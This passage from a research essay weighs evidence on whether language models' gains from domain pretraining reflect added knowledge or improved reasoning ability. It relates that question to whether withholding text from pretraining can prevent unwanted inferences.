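Text about a subject often shows how to use the facts it contains. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of such text in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They sampled 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data and estimated how much each document had influenced each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Their method approximates, without retraining the model, how the probability of an answer would change if a document were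 given more or less weight in training.

For 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model, and 30% with the larger one, the 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. This almost never happened for the mathematical questions. A document that influenced the model's answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence its answers to other slope questions in a similar way, and many of the most influential documents used formulas or code to show how to calculate a slope.

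A page that works through one problem therefore seems to help with other problems of the same kind. A beekeeping manual that explains how to estimate a colony's honey stores from the weight of the hive may raise q as well as p.

The study covers only three simple kinds of mathematics, though, and its main result concerns questions of the same kind, so it doesn't show that text about slopes makes a model better at reasoning in general. Skills like calculating slopes are hard to classify as either knowledge or general ability. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. A developer may care more about where a skill comes from than how to classify it. If a model can learn to calculate slopes only from text about slopes, as the jump in Gu and colleagues' experiment suggests, withholding that text prevents the model from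 learning the skill.

Han and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence that part of a domain dose teaches a model how to use knowledge. Medical question-and-answer text made training on QuALITY documents more effective. Questions about the QuALITY texts themselves helped most, and extra training can't explain their advantage, because the runs that included them had less text in total than the runs with medical questions.

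The same design can roughly split a gain into practice and facts. Suppose that a model scores 55% after training on domain documents alone, 59% after training on the same documents with questions from another domain, and 62% with questions from its own domain. About 4 of the 7 points would then come from practice and 3 from facts. (These figures are invented, and the split is fair only if all three models train on the same amount of text and the same documents, with ordinary text filling the gap in the first run.)

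The content of a dose can therefore matter as much as its size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using an artificial world of 512 facts built from 64 entities and 8 relations. They trained a small transformer on every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in worked examples that chained several together. They then tested it on chains that included facts missing from the worked examples. A mixture of single facts and worked examples gave higher accuracy than either kind of text alone. The best mixture generally had a larger share of single facts when the chains were longer, perhaps because each long example takes up so much of a fixed training budget. So two experimenters who add equal doses of text about the same subject could get different curves because one used encyclopedia entries and the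 other used a textbook with exercises.

### Does general ability stay fixed?

Many people expect mathematics to train reasoning in general, so mathematical text is a natural place to look for wider effects. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took two models that had undergone continued pretraining on such text and compared each with the model it started from. All four received the same training on general conversations before the tests.

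DeepSeekMath scored higher than its starting model, which was specialised in code, on six of eight tests of general reasoning, and the average rose from 37.2% to 39.3%. Rho-Math scored higher than its starting model, the general model Mistral 7B, on only four, and the average fell from 42.9% to 41.6%. DeepSeekMath's largest gains, of 6 to 7 points, were on two sets of science questions. Even these may be partly gains in knowledge, because its training text may have supplied some of the science that its starting model lacked.

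One result from training on legal text is harder to explain by added knowledge. In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on six passes over 28 million tokens of American court opinions. On MMLU, a broad academic test, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.2% on the science and mathematics questions, but only from 57.6% to 57.8% on the humanities questions, which include those about law. Court opinions contain little physics, so the text probably changed how the model approached the questions.

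The team also trained a copy on the same opinions, each preceded by a language model's invented account of how the author had arrived at the text. This raised the science score to 68.3%. But the team didn't train a copy on ordinary web text, so some of the gain from plain court opinions could come from further training on any text.

Computer code is another candidate, and many developers include it in pretraining partly because they expect it to improve reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* by pretraining models from scratch on a 10-trillion-token corpus with and without standalone programs. When they removed the programs, they added more text from the other domains to keep the total amount of training the same. The programs improved coding but lowered scores on mathematical tests by about 14% overall. Zhao and colleagues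 conclude that the benefits people attribute to code come from text that mixes code or mathematics with explanations. When they raised the share of highly structured, multi-step material while keeping the amount of mathematical text fixed, scores on hard mathematical problems rose considerably and coding scores barely changed.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code tended to score lower on tests of everyday physical situations but somewhat higher on SIQA, which tests reasoning about people in social situations. These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only three levels of code, but they suggest that general abilities may not all rise or fall together as the share of code changes.

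*Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models*, the small educational-text study, found the same mixed pattern. After a billion tokens, the model had improved on HellaSwag and got worse on BoolQ. It also fell from 52.4% to 50.8% on Winogrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Guessing gives 50% on Winogrande, so the model could hardly do the task to begin with. The gain in academic knowledge that the study highlights is no more convincing, because the MMLU score rose from 23.0% to 24.9% and guessing gives 25%. The HellaSwag gain is the best evidence here that educational text improves something other than domain facts.

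Educational text is also hardly a narrow domain. The study used FineWeb-Edu, a very large collection of educational web pages. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that leaving this collection out of pretraining worsened predictions of mathematics, code and general knowledge more than leaving out any other source tested. An experimenter who treated such text as a domain would see scores rise with dose on almost every test.

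The best support for a fixed q comes from work on training order. Shinnick and Saratchandran (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, gave small models a short warm-up on abstract, computer-generated sequences before ordinary pretraining. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea to build skills separately from knowledge, since such sequences contain no facts about the world. The warm-up used 1% of the training tokens and raised scores by up to 3.9 points on questions that require a chain of facts. The same kind of data gave no benefit when it was added after pretraining. If other reasoning skills also form early, continued pretraining on domain text would leave them mostly unchanged.

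That would make a curve easier to interpret but less useful for predicting the effect of a filter. A filter removes text from all of pretraining, including the period when the model might have learned general skills from it, and continued pretraining wouldn't show the loss of those skills.

The shifts in these experiments are mostly a few points in either direction, while the EntiGraph curve rose by only about five points for each tenfold increase in the dose. An experimenter who assumes a constant q could easily attribute a large part of such a rise to knowledge when it came from a change in skill.

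### Reading the four shapes

Each shape of curve has at least one explanation in terms of p and one in terms of q.

| Shape | If knowledge explains it | If capability explains it | Measurement that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rise, then plateau | The questions need a few facts that the model learns quickly | A little training gets the model to use facts it already had | The same dose and format of text from another domain |
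| Slow climb | The model learns ever rarer facts | The model gradually gets better at using facts | Open-book accuracy at every dose |
| Jump | Each question needs several facts, or the facts pass a threshold frequency | The model learns a procedure | New questions that use the same procedure, with the facts in the prompt |
| Flat line | The model doesn't learn the facts, or already knew them | The model learns the facts but can't use them | Recall and open-book accuracy at the smallest and largest doses |

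Accuracy can rise quickly with very little text. Zhou and colleagues report on LIMO, a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 817 mathematical problems with long worked solutions. The fine-tuning raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 26.4% to 44.5% and made answers about four times as long. The mathematical solutions can't have taught the model facts about the puzzles. In another experiment with about 1,000 examples, shortening the solutions turned a gain on the same puzzles into a loss. If a small dose of beekeeping text included long explanations, accuracy on beekeeping questions might rise quickly for the same reason.

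If inference scores jump, the experimenter should first check whether recall explains it, because the several-facts formula shows that a smooth rise in recall can produce a steep inference curve. If recall can't account for the steepness, the next step is to test the procedure with facts the model has never seen. For example, a model that has learned to calculate slopes should be able to find the slope between any two points. If models trained on doses above the jump answer these questions correctly and those trained on doses below it don't, that would indicate a new skill, though possibly a narrow one.

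A flat line can have causes other than limited capability. Suppose inference accuracy stays at 25%, which is chance on four-option questions. If recall also stays at chance, the model hasn't learned the facts, perhaps because they appeared at too low a mixing ratio, and the experiment doesn't test its ability to make the inference. If recall rises to 90% while open-book accuracy stays near 25%, the model can't make the inference even when the prompt includes the fact. If recall and open-book accuracy are both high, the model has learned the fact and can use it when the prompt includes it, but doesn't retrieve it on its own. In that case, more training on questions, or more time to reason in writing, might be enough to make the unwanted inference appear.

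### Putting the text in the prompt

The open-book comparison is the most informative of these measurements because it holds knowledge nearly constant. Yang and colleagues ran it at both ends of their EntiGraph curve, using a search system to retrieve passages from the articles.

| Llama 3 8B | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Before EntiGraph training | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| After EntiGraph training | 56.22% | 62.60% |

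Before training, giving the model the retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 39.49% to 60.35%, a gain of 20.86 points. Training on synthetic text raised closed-book accuracy from 39.49% to 56.22%, a gain of 16.73 points, or about 80% of the gain from retrieval.

But accuracy with retrieval also rose, by 2.25 points. The dose closed about 72% (16.73 / 23.11) of the gap to this new ceiling. The ceiling wouldn't have moved if the training had added only facts from the articles and retrieval had already supplied them all.

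These four numbers give rough estimates of p and q. The questions have four options, so 25 points are subtracted from each score for guessing. Closed-book accuracy then rises from 14.49 to 31.22 points, a factor of 2.15. Accuracy with retrieval, which stands in for q, rises from 35.35 to 37.60, a factor of 1.06. Dividing closed-book accuracy by accuracy with retrieval gives p, which rises from 41% to 83%, a factor of 2.03. On this estimate, nearly all of the improvement came from knowledge.

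The starting value of 41% is surely too high for a set of obscure articles, because the untrained model probably got many answers right by ruling out implausible options. If we treat its entire closed-book score as guesswork, p rises from 0% to 72%, which makes the case for knowledge even stronger.

Retrieval also supplies the facts imperfectly. For 99.63% of the questions, the search system found at least one passage from the right article, but the answer may be elsewhere in that article. A trained model could fill in a missing passage from memory, so part of the 2.25-point rise may come from knowledge too. Placing the whole article in the prompt would avoid this problem, but Yang and colleagues did so only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 72.60% and 86.09%. Because both models had the same text, the 13-point difference between them comes mostly from ability.

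Han and colleagues found that training improved accuracy with retrieval by a relative 9.1% on average across their models and datasets, compared with 3.7% for EntiGraph. The larger gain may be because their question-and-answer text taught models to use retrieved passages better, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Another form of the comparison removes facts from the prompt one by one. *FinEval-KR* (2025) did this with financial problems and found that accuracy fell as more key knowledge was removed. With all the key knowledge in the prompt, GPT-4o still got about 7.5% of the problems wrong. The test requires no training, so a developer can easily run it on a finished model as a first check on whether an inference depends on facts that the developer could withhold.

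For unwanted inferences, though, an open-book prompt makes the task too easy. If the prompt contains a commuter's complaint and the sentence "Drivers in Melbourne make hook turns", even a weak model will name Melbourne. The hard part of the original task was noticing that the hook turn mattered and recalling the fact unaided. Open-book accuracy therefore tends to overestimate q. A fairer test would hide the sentence among fifty others about driving customs in other cities and ask about the commuter. The experimenter could also ask directly where drivers make hook turns. If a model answers this correctly but can't place the commuter, its failure isn't due to missing knowledge.

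### The same problem in two domains

A different check uses *IsoSci* (2026), which pairs science problems that have the same solution steps but require facts from different fields. If a model trained on chemistry text improves only on the chemistry problems, it probably learned chemistry facts. If it improves equally on their physics counterparts, the text probably made it better at solving problems.

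*IsoSci* varied extended reasoning rather than domain text. It made five comparisons between a model set up to reason at length and a counterpart that wasn't, in some cases the same model with its reasoning mode switched on and off. In 91.3% of the problem pairs where extended reasoning helped, it helped on only one of the two problems. The study concludes that extended reasoning helps models find and apply facts but doesn't improve the logical procedure.

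The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because if reasoning made a model slightly better at every problem, the newly correct answers would be scattered more or less at random and would seldom include both members of the same pair. In the comparison involving the reasoning model QwQ-32B, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in each of the two fields, which looks like a general improvement, yet 77.8% of the individual gains appeared on only one side of a pair. In a dose-response experiment, comparing the average gain in each domain would be safer than counting pairs.

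### Model size doesn't isolate ability

Varying model size as well as dose may not separate ability from knowledge, because model size seems to affect knowledge too. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, trading model size against the amount of training text at each level. For the same compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for code.

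This is nearly the opposite of the simple reading. Knowledge takes up capacity, so a larger model can score higher on an inference question because it has stored more facts. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. With the least compute they tested, they also varied the share of relevant text and found that knowledge still favoured larger models when the shares were equal.

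However, they used code as a stand-in for reasoning, although the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that skill with code isn't the same as general reasoning, and they added more of the whole pretraining mixture, not a larger dose from one domain. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by separating the answers that models retrieve immediately from the adjustments they make by reasoning. It found that both improve with model size, but knowledge improves more.

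### Can a model rebuild what a developer withholds?

On some tasks, reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts, which supports the view that withholding text can limit a model's knowledge without much loss of general capability. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that training on mathematical reasoning didn't carry over well to medical questions, largely because the models lacked medical knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding, and training on coding improved mathematics, but neither improved tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. Ruis and colleagues' results also support this view, since factual answers depended on a small number of documents, which a filter could in principle find. And the filtered biology models did well when the prompt supplied the missing passage, so removing the facts had left the ability to use them mostly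 intact.

The opposing view is that a capable model will rebuild the inference from whatever remains. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which GPT-3.5 identified a hidden city from distances alone, although no document named it. The view also fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents stating the answer ranked among the most influential less often for the larger model, which may mean that the larger model drew on a wider range of evidence. This support is weak because the two models had partly different factual questions and the sample covered only some of the pretraining data. Mathematical procedures came from many documents that each had a small effect, so removing a few would change little.

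The two sides are partly discussing different inferences. A model with better reasoning still couldn't work out that drivers in Tarnholt pay with brass tokens, but it might well infer the link between hook turns and Melbourne from tram maps and travellers' complaints.

Even if careful controls establish that the rise in a dose-response curve comes entirely from knowledge, the curve shows only that the added text is enough to support the inference. It can't settle this disagreement, because withholding the text works only if the text is also necessary, and a model might reach the same answer through other facts. For example, someone who learns about hook turns from a driving manual could have learned about them from a tram driver's memoir.

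A different choice of dose would test necessity more directly. Researchers could start with models of several sizes, all trained without any explicit statement linking hook turns to Melbourne. They would then add graded amounts of related text, such as descriptions of the city's trams and junctions, that still left out the statement. If accuracy on the commuter question rose with the dose, and rose faster in larger models than in smaller ones that recalled the related text about equally well, the models would be inferring the missing fact. If accuracy stayed near chance at every dose and size, even though the models could recall the related facts and could use the missing one when it was in the prompt, withholding the explicit text would look much more promising.
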